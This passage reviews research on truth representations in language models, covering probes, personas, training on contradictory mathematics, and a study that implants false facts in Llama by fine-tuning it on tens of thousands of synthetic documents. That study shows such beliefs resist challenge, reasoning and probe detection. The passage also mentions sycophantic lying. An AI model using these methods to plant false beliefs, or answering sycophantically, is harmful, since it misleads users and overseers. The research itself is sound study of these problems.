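Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its pre-training, so one can check when a truth direction appears. Ravfogel and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B and gave it groups of four CounterFact statements, in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model's top answer for the last statement was correct and how well a probe could tell a true context from a false one. They also measured the entropy gap, which is how much more uncertain the model was after a false context. A selection of their results:

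| Training step | Top answer correct | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 110,000 | 84.9% | 0.485 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The AUC rose from 0.383 to 0.831. An untrained network should score about 0.5, so the starting value of 0.383 suggests that these measurements can be off by about 0.1. The drop at step 130,000 may therefore be noise, but the overall rise is too large and too steady to be noise.

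The pattern only loosely resembles the two phases. Memorisation, uncertainty and the probe's score all began to rise at about step 3,000, but memorisation rose faster and levelled off sooner. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training, whereas the small networks were trained on a fixed list. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes an earlier study in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pre-training.

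Pythia-6.9B seems to use a different mechanism from the small transformer. The researchers found no sign that normalisation produces its truth direction, which becomes clearer gradually over many layers. In the models that *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examined, probes were most accurate in the middle layers. The hypothesis about why a truth direction is useful could still be right, since it doesn't depend on how a network computes the direction.

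A second test used Llama-3-8B, a pre-trained model from Meta, and statements about the languages people speak. After two false statements, the model gave the correct answer to the next one 4.55 times less probability than after two true ones. The true and false versions have the same form, so to react differently to them the model must in some sense compare them with what it learned before. The drop in probability is expected if the model has learned that errors come in groups, but it also fits ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up from its prompt that the task is to give wrong answers.

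Ravfogel and colleagues then tried to undo the effect. They averaged the model's layer 11 activations separately for true and false statements, then added three times the difference between the averages to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The direction of that difference therefore affects what the model writes, at least for the relation used to compute it.

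### Context can reverse the direction

In the small network, a single hidden variable determines whether a whole sequence is true or false, and a mismatch in the first pair lowers the network's confidence in whatever comes next. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), cites this account and tests how stable the directions that separate true from false are in Google's Gemma 3, mainly in the version with 27 billion weights.

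Researchers first found a direction in a language model's activations that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the two groups had switched sides, with the incorrect answers now on the "factual" side. The original direction may therefore have tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was true.

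To rule this out, the researchers fitted a new direction with the opposite-day prompts included, so that it had to pick out the correct answer in both situations. They replayed conversations written in advance, including one in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. The new direction still worked for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but it reversed for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

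A single switch for true and false text can't produce this combination, because if the conversation had led Gemma to treat all the text as unreliable, the general questions should have been affected too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role the conversation calls for. A character in a role-play may be wrong about its own nature and still know basic physics.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

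Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that language models learn to group the sources of their training text. Sources that are usually right, such as encyclopaedias and established news outlets, may also share a formal style and agree on many facts. Together they form a truthful persona. A model that recognises this persona from part of a text can continue the text truthfully, even on a topic it has never read about from that source.

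They tested this first on Alpaca, a pre-trained model further trained to follow instructions. A probe could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from the model's activations as it processed the question, before it had generated any of the answer. The probe's F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error, peaked at about 65%, which was better than guessing but far from reliable. The prediction must therefore have depended on something about the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it.

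Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions and tested it on unrelated questions of the same type. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before the fine-tuning and 74% after. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice in answering questions can't explain the improvement. But on a different set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered it, to 31%.

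These results come from a pre-trained model, but Joshi and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token for the agent that produced it. Each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning were addition and its false meaning subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1, depending on which meaning the agent used. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%.

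Some agents appeared with only three of the four operators in training. When Joshi and colleagues tested the model on the fourth, it predicted correct answers for agents that had been right about the other three and wrong answers for those that had been wrong. In a comparison dataset, each agent that appeared with all four operators was right about only two of them, with little overlap between agents. The model trained on this dataset generalised erratically. It even predicted wrong answers for the most truthful of the agents seen with only three operators, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about the fourth.

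So the model needed groups of agents who were right or wrong together, much as the network of Ravfogel and colleagues needed pairs of statements that were right or wrong together. Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona account. The main difference is that the agent token, like a define tag, identifies the source of every equation, while the four-token sequences contain no such clue. In real text, a source's style and vocabulary would have to provide it. A network can recognise a false four-token sequence only by comparing it with what it has memorised, which makes the task harder and rules out the possibility that the network has merely learned what unreliable sources look like.

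The arithmetic experiment also has a weaker notion of truth. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, and the experiment where they probed for truthfulness had equal numbers of truthful and untruthful agents. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout that experiment would not change anything the network could learn. It learned that there were two groups of agents, but the data didn't show which group was right. In the four-token data, the correct attribute is also the most common one, which gives the network a basis for treating true and false statements differently. Other experiments, on correct and incorrect mathematics, directly address whether a model comes to prefer one of two contradictory answers when both are equally common.

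Further probing in the arithmetic experiment suggests how a model could switch between personas. Just before the model gave an answer, its activations contained both the true and the false result, whichever agent was speaking. For the most truthful agent, one probe recovered the true result every time and another recovered the false result 79% of the time, compared with 24% for an unrelated operation. The model apparently computes both answers and then outputs one. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness would only have to change which answer the model outputs, which might explain why it can work with little data. For Alpaca, a fifth of the training data was enough for the full effect.

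### One direction or several

Neither the four-token networks nor the CounterFact models had to recognise falsehood across different subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), tests for this ability in pre-trained models, mainly a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. The group collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

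The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUC of about 0.55). Yet a probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have several truth directions at once, some more general than others. When they removed the general directions from the activations, they also found directions that worked for one type of statement and were close to useless for the rest.

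They then tested, on factual questions only, which directions affect a smaller Llama model's answers. Steering along the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, on average, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is merely a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can find it even though the model doesn't use it. If so, the boundary shared by arithmetic and capital cities would be weaker evidence of how a model works than it seems. This would also explain why steering worked for Ravfogel and colleagues, who had computed their direction from statements about a single relation.

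Other recent results count against a single, fixed truth direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them considerably. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. It also reports that when a model plays a character from another era, the direction that separates what people of that era believed from what they thought false is almost unrelated to the ordinary truth direction.

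All of these models were pre-trained, so they can't show whether a network needs the variety of ordinary text to learn a general direction. One way to find out would be to extend the four-token design, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, by mixing birthplaces, capitals and currencies in the same sequences and making the statements in each sequence either all true or all false. A network trained from scratch on such data would make better predictions if it treated a false capital as a reason to doubt a birthplace in the same sequence. It could do this with one shared direction, or learn a separate check for each relation and combine the results.

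## Training from scratch on correct and incorrect mathematics

The small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained developed a truth direction, but the correct attribute of each subject was also the most common one in the training data, so a network could favour it by following frequency. Krestnikov removed this advantage by training transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. If a network still gives more probability to the correct solutions, something other than frequency must be responsible.

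Krestnikov first published the work in March 2026 and has since revised it heavily. The revised paper uses a different main measure, draws on more than 500 training runs and withdraws several of the original claims. The remaining results are much weaker than the original ones looked, and the reasons for the change matter for any experiment that compares true statements with false ones.

### One problem with two kinds of mistake

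The problems cover arithmetic, factorisation, equations and derivatives. A program writes out each solution step by step and checks the correct ones with algebra software. The networks process the text one character at a time. They start with random weights, so before training they have no learned association between the characters "15" and 3 × 5.

One of the published examples asks for a simpler form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The last column applies the paper's false rule to the same problem:

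| | Correct | Random error | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 |
| Step 2 | 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 | 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 | 6x + 5 − 4x = 2x + 5 |
| Answer | 2x + 15 | 2x + 11 | 2x + 5 |

The random error is a slip in one step. The slip differs from problem to problem, so a network can't use one to predict another. In the last column, the mistake is a rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term in the brackets. The program applies it to every problem of this type, so 4(x + 3) becomes 4x + 3. A network can learn this rule from examples the same way it learns the right one.

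The main corpora contain 5,000 problems, and each uses either random errors or consistent false rules. The original networks had 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million weights, and later ones had up to 3.08 billion.

### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

In the original paper, Krestnikov measured preference by pair accuracy, the share of test problems on which the network had lower error on a correct solution than on an incorrect one. When the incorrect solutions contained random errors, pair accuracy rose from 65.3% in the smallest network to 85.2% in the 86-million-weight one. When they followed a consistent false rule, it stayed between 43.5% and 51.0%. The networks seemed to have a strong preference for correct answers that grew with size and disappeared when the errors followed a rule.

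But a network can reach high pair accuracy without preferring the truth. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among 12 possible errors, so that each error gets about 4.2%. The right answer is more probable than any single error, so pair accuracy is 100%. Yet if the network samples answers from these probabilities, it will be wrong half the time, as often as its training data is.

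A network can rank the right answer above the error in every pair even if it gives most of its probability to errors. If it gives the right answer 20% and splits the rest evenly among the 12 errors, each error gets only 6.7%. So 50% is the right benchmark for pair accuracy only when there is one possible error, as with a consistent false rule. The contrast between the two conditions in the original paper is roughly what one would expect from networks that reproduce the frequencies in their data and have no preference for correct answers.

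The revised paper instead adds up the probability of all the errors that the program could have produced for a problem. The correct answer's share is:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + Σₖ p(errorₖ))

For the network with 12 errors, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.0417) = 0.5. The frequency-matching null is therefore 0.500 for any number of possible errors. Krestnikov measures the share on the training problems because each appeared equally often with a correct and an incorrect solution, which makes the null exact. A network scores 0.5 if it has memorised both solutions to a problem or if it has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong.

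### A modest preference at 86 million weights

With random errors, the correct answer's share in the 86-million-weight network was 59.0%, and pair accuracy was 87.4%. Pair accuracy, the old measure, therefore made the preference for correct answers look about four times as large, at 37 points above one half instead of 9.

Networks of this size also showed the preference on a second corpus. Smaller networks showed no preference on the main corpus, although even the smallest scored 65.3% on pair accuracy. Larger networks are better at working out the one right answer, which raises its probability above that of any single error. This increases pair accuracy whether or not the errors lose probability as a group.

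Krestnikov also replicated the result in networks with 1.12 to 3.08 billion weights. These networks trained for only 0.44 of a pass through their data, so the replication can't show whether the preference would survive long training.

Below 86 million weights, the kind of error made a difference only when the networks wrote out solutions. This test has a weakness similar to pair accuracy's. If the correct answer has half the probability, a network that always writes its most probable answer will be right when the errors split the other half, but will face a tie when there is only one wrong answer. The test was also harder, because one wrong character can spoil a solution. An earlier version of the paper reports that the 86-million-weight network got 53% of its written solutions correct.

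The error is lowest at an even split, so the training objective penalizes a share of 59%, though only by about 0.024 bits per problem. The preference must therefore come from how a real network learns with limited size and training time.

A plausible reason is that learning to multiply out brackets correctly helps the network with many problems, while learning a random error helps only with that error. Correct solutions would then gain probability faster than incorrect ones. This resembles gradient alignment, one proposed explanation of the tag effect.

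A network could also reach such a share without preferring correct answers. Suppose it assigns 50% of its probability to the right answer, 35% to the errors on the list, and 15% to wrong answers that the program could never have produced. The share is then 0.5 / 0.85, or 58.8%, even though the network is wrong half the time, because it hasn't learned exactly which mistakes are possible. To distinguish this from a real preference, one would also need to know how much probability falls outside the list.

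### Consistent false rules

When the errors followed a rule, the correct answer's share was 43.5% to 48.8%. The networks did not filter out the false rule and, if anything, slightly favoured it.

Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the length of the solutions. A false rule that drops a coefficient tends to produce slightly shorter text. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its characters, so each extra character can lower it. On this account, the networks gave the two rules about equal weight, and the shortfall came from the difference in length rather than a bias toward falsehood.

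The corpus contained no evidence from which the networks could learn which rule is mathematically correct. Nothing in it connects 3(2x + 5) with three bags that each hold two boxes and five loose marbles. The equation 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 is a pattern of characters like any other, and the rule behind it holds throughout its half of the data.

The one exception is a condition with a single false rule, in a separate series of corpora. Networks therefore failed to filter out consistent errors in most of these experiments, but this is not a general law. Some false rules may be harder for a network to learn than the correct ones, so it could favor the correct rules even when the errors are consistent.

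### The withdrawn claim about compression

In the original paper, Krestnikov explained the results by compression. A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it into fewer bits. Krestnikov proposed that networks prefer whichever set of answers has the shortest description, and called this the Compression–Consistency Principle.

The rules of algebra are enough to describe all the correct solutions. Solutions with a consistent false rule are just as easy to describe, because one rule has replaced another. But random errors have no common description, so a compressor has to store each one separately, and the space needed grows with the number of problems. If networks behave like compressors, they should favour correct solutions over random errors but be as likely to learn a consistent false rule as the correct one.

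The hypothesis also predicts that, in cases in between, adding a second false rule will make the errors much harder to compress. Suppose there are two false rules, and the program picks one at random for each incorrect solution. Each rule is short, but a full description must also include a selector, which records which rule applies to each problem. The selector takes one bit per problem, or 5,000 bits for 5,000 problems. With *N* rules, it takes log₂ *N* bits per problem.

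The original results seemed to confirm this. The table gives pair accuracy for the 3.5-million-weight network, next to the probability that a network with no preference would give to each wrong answer if the correct answer had 50%:

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Each wrong answer under frequency matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 10% |
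| 10 | 88.3% | 5% |

The paper's most striking result was the jump between one false rule and two. Krestnikov argued that it couldn't come from the wording of the errors, since the individual rules were no more complicated than before. The last column shows that it needn't involve compression either. With one false rule, the right and wrong answers each have half the probability, so the comparison is a tie. Adding a second rule cuts each wrong answer's share to a quarter, which makes the right answer more probable than either. An ideal frequency-matching network would jump from a tie to 100%, and a small, imperfect one could easily jump from 47% to 78%.

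A more direct test used gzip, a file-compression program. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where gzip compressed the correct solutions better than the incorrect ones (a rank correlation of 0.68, *p* = 0.042). But the largest difference in compression came from random errors about an invented world, where pair accuracy was only 57.7%. Random errors in mathematics produced a difference about one-twelfth as large and a pair accuracy of 79.5%. The correlation was also calculated from pair accuracy, so a flaw in that measure affects the correlation too.

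The revised paper reports the experiments with several rules and the measurements of description length as negative controls. An earlier version presented them as evidence for a mechanism. The revised paper still discusses compression as one possible interpretation of the results.

### A selector that a network can learn

A better test keeps several false rules but lets the network predict which one applies. For example, one rule might apply when the first number in a problem is odd and another when it is even. Incorrect solutions would still make up half the data, so the predictability of the rule would be the only intended difference.

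The share suits this comparison because it adds up the probability of the whole family of false rules. A network with no preference would score 0.500 with either kind of selector, so dividing the probability among more answers can't produce a difference between the two.

Krestnikov found that the correct answer's share was about 5 points above the null when the selector was not learnable and about 7 points below the null when it was learnable. Making the selector learnable therefore turned a slight preference for correct answers into a slight preference for false ones. This difference of about 12 points is the paper's best evidence that the predictability of errors affects how much probability a network gives them.

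The result fits the compression hypothesis, because with a learnable selector the network doesn't have to record which rule applies to each problem. But it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a network can learn a predictable choice of rule but not a random one. Krestnikov also acknowledges that the corpora differed in other ways, which may account for some of the 12 points.

A share below one half is also hard to interpret. The network may favour the false solutions, perhaps because they are shorter or because their rules are easier to learn. Alternatively, the measure may be biased downwards, and the network may have a weaker preference than measured, or none.

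Models trained only on correct solutions give some idea of the bias. A perfect model of such data would have a share of 100%. A real network always assigns a little probability to answers it has never seen, and the formula adds this up over every error on the list. If the network gave 0.5% to each of 12 errors and the rest to the right answer, its share would be 94%. Krestnikov reports that the measure is indeed biased downwards, and that the size of the bias depends on the network's architecture.

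This bias works against the 59.0% for random errors, so it makes that figure somewhat more convincing and the figures below one half less convincing. If the leak is about the same size in both corpora, it is unlikely to explain the whole 12-point difference between the selectors, but the corpora are not matched, so its size may differ. Krestnikov does not resolve why the shares fall below the null. The change between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than the final share, which is 7 points below the null.

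### Wikipedia and other ordinary text

Mathematics is unusual in having one right answer and a fixed procedure for finding it, so Krestnikov tested whether the difference between random and consistent errors extends to real text. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from 10,000 Wikipedia articles and made false versions by replacing names and numbers. The random version replaced each name with another of the same type, so "Paris" might become "Kumamoto". The consistent version changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The networks trained on equal amounts of original and altered text.

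On new paragraphs, the networks assigned the original a higher probability in 71% of pairs with random replacements and in 46% with consistent ones. The difference looks similar to the one in mathematics, but the 71% figure has the same weakness. Random replacements come from a large pool of names, so any particular one gets a low probability even from a network that gives wrong names half of the total probability.

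The random version also makes the paragraph incoherent. If it replaces Paris, the Seine and the Louvre with unrelated names, the new names no longer fit together, and a network could reject the text for this reason without having learned anything about France. With the consistent replacements, Tokyo is still in Japan, and the paragraph reads like an ordinary article.

Krestnikov later changed only one name in a paragraph and reports a negative result. This seriously limits the claim that the effect carries over to natural language, because a single wrong name in an otherwise accurate article is a common kind of factual error, and a more demanding test of factual knowledge than a paragraph in which every name is wrong.

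Scores also varied with what was replaced. In the random version, pair accuracy was 77.1% for countries and cities, 69.9% for people and 61.0% for numbers. One would expect this pattern if the networks were detecting whether a word suits its context, because the words around a city's name often indicate its country, but the text about a football match rarely indicates how many people attended.

The results from the invented world were less clear. Krestnikov wrote rules about its animals, plants, minerals and potions, such as that a crystal glows above a certain temperature, and gave each rule some alternative false outcomes. The smallest network favoured the correct outcome in only 39.8% of pairs with two alternatives, and in 60.0% with 16. Neither compression nor simple frequency matching predicts a figure below 50% for two alternatives. The scoring may partly explain this, because it used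 the average error per character. A long phrase like "has dense armor plates" is easy to complete after the first few letters, so it can have a lower average error than a shorter, more probable phrase.

Another experiment mixed the contradictory mathematics into ordinary web text, with the mathematics making up 8% of the training data. An early report gives a pair accuracy of 76.8% with random errors and 46.7% with consistent ones, though the revised paper treats the experiment as descriptive only. The 46.7% figure is still informative because consistent errors give each problem only one false answer, which avoids the problem of divided probability. The general text did not lead the network to reject the false rule. But the network was small by current standards and was learning the general text and the false rule at the same time, so a model that had already learned algebra from pre-training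 might react differently.

### Evidence from other researchers

No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of these experiments. The preference also appeared on a second corpus, but that corpus is Krestnikov's own, so it tests whether the result depends on one set of problems and isn't an independent check. The code and the scores from individual runs are public, so an independent check should be fairly easy.

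The nearest outside evidence comes from *Formality is Favored* (2024), which studied what language models learn from texts that disagree about facts. The models favoured texts with certain features, such as a formal style, and larger models had a stronger preference. The preference for a feature seemed to depend on whether texts with that feature usually agreed with the majority. The researchers could create new preferences and erase old ones by changing how often those texts agreed with the majority.

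This is close to the define-tag result, since a feature of the text comes to mark it as reliable because of that feature's record. But it doesn't replicate the mathematical experiments, which have no majority and no style or tag to mark the incorrect solutions, so Krestnikov's networks could use only the content of the solutions. *Formality is Favored* still supports the general point that agreement within the training data, rather than truth, can determine which claims a model favours.

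### Whether the training objective favours truth

In these experiments, a network that starts from random weights, with no prior knowledge of mathematics, can learn to favour correct solutions slightly when they follow rules and the errors are scattered. This tendency does not protect it from an error that follows a rule of its own, since next-token prediction does not favour truth as such.

Real text rarely contains true and false claims in equal numbers. In an earlier design, in which each problem appeared only once, Krestnikov varied the proportion of correct solutions for the smallest network. The figures are pair accuracies:

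| Correct and incorrect solutions | Random errors | Consistent false rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 80% | 47.2% |
| 40% and 60% | 79% | 27.8% |
| 30% and 70% | 75% | 14.7% |
| 20% and 80% | 69% | 9.6% |
| 10% and 90% | 67% | Not reported |

The original paper concluded from the middle column that a model can prefer true solutions even when nine in ten are wrong. Frequency matching could also explain this result. If the incorrect 90% were spread evenly over 12 errors, each error would account for 7.5% of solutions, less than the 10% for the correct answer. The last column is more reliable because each problem has only one false answer, and there the network followed the majority. When false solutions made up 60% of the data, it favoured them in nearly three-quarters of pairs.

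If this carried over to ordinary text, a model would have much more difficulty with a popular misconception that people repeat in the same form than with a date that they misremember in many different ways.

Unlike the false rules, a false claim in ordinary text can conflict with other things people write about. Someone who uses a(b + c) = ab + c to set a price will eventually find that the bill is wrong. Krestnikov tested a version of this by adding a check to each solution, such as substituting a number into both sides of an equation. If the solution is correct, the two sides are equal. For 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 with x = 1, the left side is 21 and the right side is 11, a difference of 10. For 4(x + 3) = 4x + 3, the difference is 9.

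In the smallest network, pair accuracy was 70.9% with the check and 44.3% when Krestnikov removed it from the same tasks. With the check, accuracy ranged from 95.8% for arithmetic that the check undid step by step to 34.8% for tangent lines, where the check was only approximate and could hide the error. These scores predate the new measure, and the variety of differences that a false rule leaves could inflate them.

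The advantage also shrank as the networks grew, to 64.2% at about 11 million weights and 60.6% at 86 million. This may be partly because the differences are not random. For this false rule and x = 1, the difference is always (a − 1)c, where *a* is the number outside the brackets and *c* is the second term inside them. A large enough network could learn this formula along with the false rule, and the check would then no longer put the false rule at a disadvantage. But all the networks trained for the same number of steps, and only two runs used the largest size, so the decline may not persist with more training.

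## What pre-training contributes to recognising and absorbing facts

Krestnikov's networks learned a false rule of algebra at the same time as the correct one. A large pre-trained model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal before it is trained on a false claim, and some of that knowledge may conflict with the claim. In the main experiment on this, the degree of conflict mattered far more than who made the claim.

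### Implanting false facts in a large model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to treat false statements as true. They chose 24 statements ranging from minor news events to errors in basic physics. For each one, they prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which the statement is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. Another language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.

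They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture, one false fact at a time. For comparison, they put the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. A third method, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute.

One of the false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could repeat this claim without using it, so Slocum and colleagues included some tests that never mentioned it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

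The fine-tuned and the prompted models both used most of the false facts in such tasks. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged. When models were fine-tuned on a fixed total of 40,000 documents, more varied documents made little difference to results on direct questions but greatly improved them on indirect ones.

False facts implanted by fine-tuning withstood challenge better than those given in a prompt. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but one of the implanted facts was that it passed. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then answered that the amendment had failed, but the fine-tuned model still answered that it had passed,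 by 52% to 48%. Fine-tuned models also kept to most of the false facts through four rounds of argument with another language model.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between accepting and rejecting a fact partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may be because nobody has trained such models to question what they have learned.

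### Plausible claims and absurd ones

The 24 facts fall into four grades of plausibility. Slocum and colleagues plot the rates of false answers for each grade as bars, but the pattern is clear from their description and from a count of how many false facts escaped a strict probe:

| Grade | Example of a false claim | When challenged | Missed by the strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Model kept to it | All |
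| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Model kept to it | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Model mostly kept to it | None |
| Error in basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Model often gave it up | None |

The first row provides little evidence about fine-tuning, because Llama often preferred the false version before any fine-tuning. The true events in this grade tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions they did not happen.

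Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of linear probe. They trained the ordinary kind on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. A fact counted as implanted only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true one as false. By this standard, fine-tuning worked for nearly everything except the most absurd claims. Prompting did too, although the prompted models stopped asserting many of the claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't distinguish a fact a model has absorbed from one it asserts only because of the prompt.

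The strict probe looks for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama, with 8 billion weights, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more subjects without fine-tuning on them. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts are an important control because without them a probe could succeed merely by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. When the researchers left them out, the probe caught more of the false events from before the cutoff.

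Absurd claims may be weaker because they conflict with much more of what the model learned in pre-training. Hardly anything else depends on whether a golfer turned down a contract. But under an inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the gravitational force to an eighth instead of a quarter, and planets couldn't keep stable orbits. Pre-training text about orbits, tides and satellites all fits the inverse square law, and 40,000 documents about an alternative don't remove what the model learned from that text.

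Three of the results fit this explanation, though Slocum and colleagues did not test it directly. First, they gave the original Llama multiple-choice questions, and the log probability it assigned to the false answer predicted how well fine-tuning would later implant that answer. On most tests, this log probability accounted for about three-fifths of the variation between facts (*r*² of about 0.6). Llama's own plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much worse predictors.

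Absurd claims also needed more text than plausible ones. Training on 10,000 documents was enough for high scores on direct questions about plausible claims, while scores for absurd ones kept improving up to 40,000. The variety of the documents mattered too. When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on only 2,000 documents, repeated many times, the rate of false answers about one absurd fact fell from 80% to 50%, but results for the more plausible facts did not get worse.

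Finally, the earlier knowledge remained. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. Qwen rarely changed its answer while reasoning. When it did, it usually switched from false to true on absurd facts and the other way on plausible ones.

The strict probe's success is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues broke a similar probe down into features that people can often recognise. Some responded to conspiracy theories or false statements about history, and others to hypothetical scenarios. But one group responded to words that suggest something is normal rather than surprising, and the synthetic documents contained far more words like "surprising" than ordinary web text does. So the probe may partly detect the documents' wording rather than whether the model treats the claims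 as false.

### Who makes the claim

If pre-training teaches a model which sources to rely on, then a false claim from a famous university should take hold better than one from nobody in particular. Slocum and colleagues tested this because of the work on define tags. They took their finished documents and had another language model make small changes to produce four new versions:

| Change to the documents | Effect on how well the false fact took hold |
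|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No difference |
| Invented but believable people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No difference |
| Everyday language in place of technical language | Lower on some tests |

In the first three versions, the model learned a false claim equally well whether the text attributed it to a famous institution, an invented one, or nobody.

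The drop in the everyday-language result may come from unfamiliar wording rather than from models trusting technical writing more. It was largest on a test where the model reads full accounts of the true and the false world, both in highly technical language, and has to pick the correct one. A model trained on everyday language may do worse there because it is less familiar with that wording. Rewriting the language also changed the documents far more than swapping names did and often made them more generic, so Slocum and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the drop.

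Other features of the documents had clearer effects. When the researchers started with a poor set of documents, making them more consistent with the description of the false world, or more direct in stating its claims, greatly increased how well the model absorbed those claims. Making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect.

Openly labelling documents as false did little to stop the model from believing them either. In one version, every document began by stating that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In another, the opening also listed which parts were untrue. Both lowered the model's acceptance of absurd claims but had little or no effect on its acceptance of other claims. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but this ability did not determine what it learned from them.

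One kind of label did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations with an instruction that described the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the instruction already contained the false facts, so the model could predict the conversations without storing anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false facts and the model still learned them.

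Sources mattered more when they were in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model an account that contradicted the false fact. The account had the least effect as a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and the most as a web search result. It also had more effect when a user presented it more confidently and authoritatively. But a false account that appeared to come from the web had just as strong an effect on the original Llama, so these results show sensitivity to presentation, not a reliable ability to tell which source is right.

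### Why tags might matter when names do not

A pre-trained model learned more from a definition when it came with a random tag that had a record of accuracy. In another experiment, the name of a respected institution made no difference. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

One difference is that the training data showed how reliable the tags were, whereas nothing in the synthetic documents linked credible names to correct answers. Any reason to rely on the names had to come from pre-training. General text may provide only weak evidence for doing so, since false articles also often cite real universities.

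The tag experiment also compared two tags within a single model, whereas the synthetic document experiment trained a separate model on each version of the documents, so credible and less credible sources never competed. The experiment with useful and junk biographies also used a single model, and a source marker helped there because both kinds of text were competing for its capacity.

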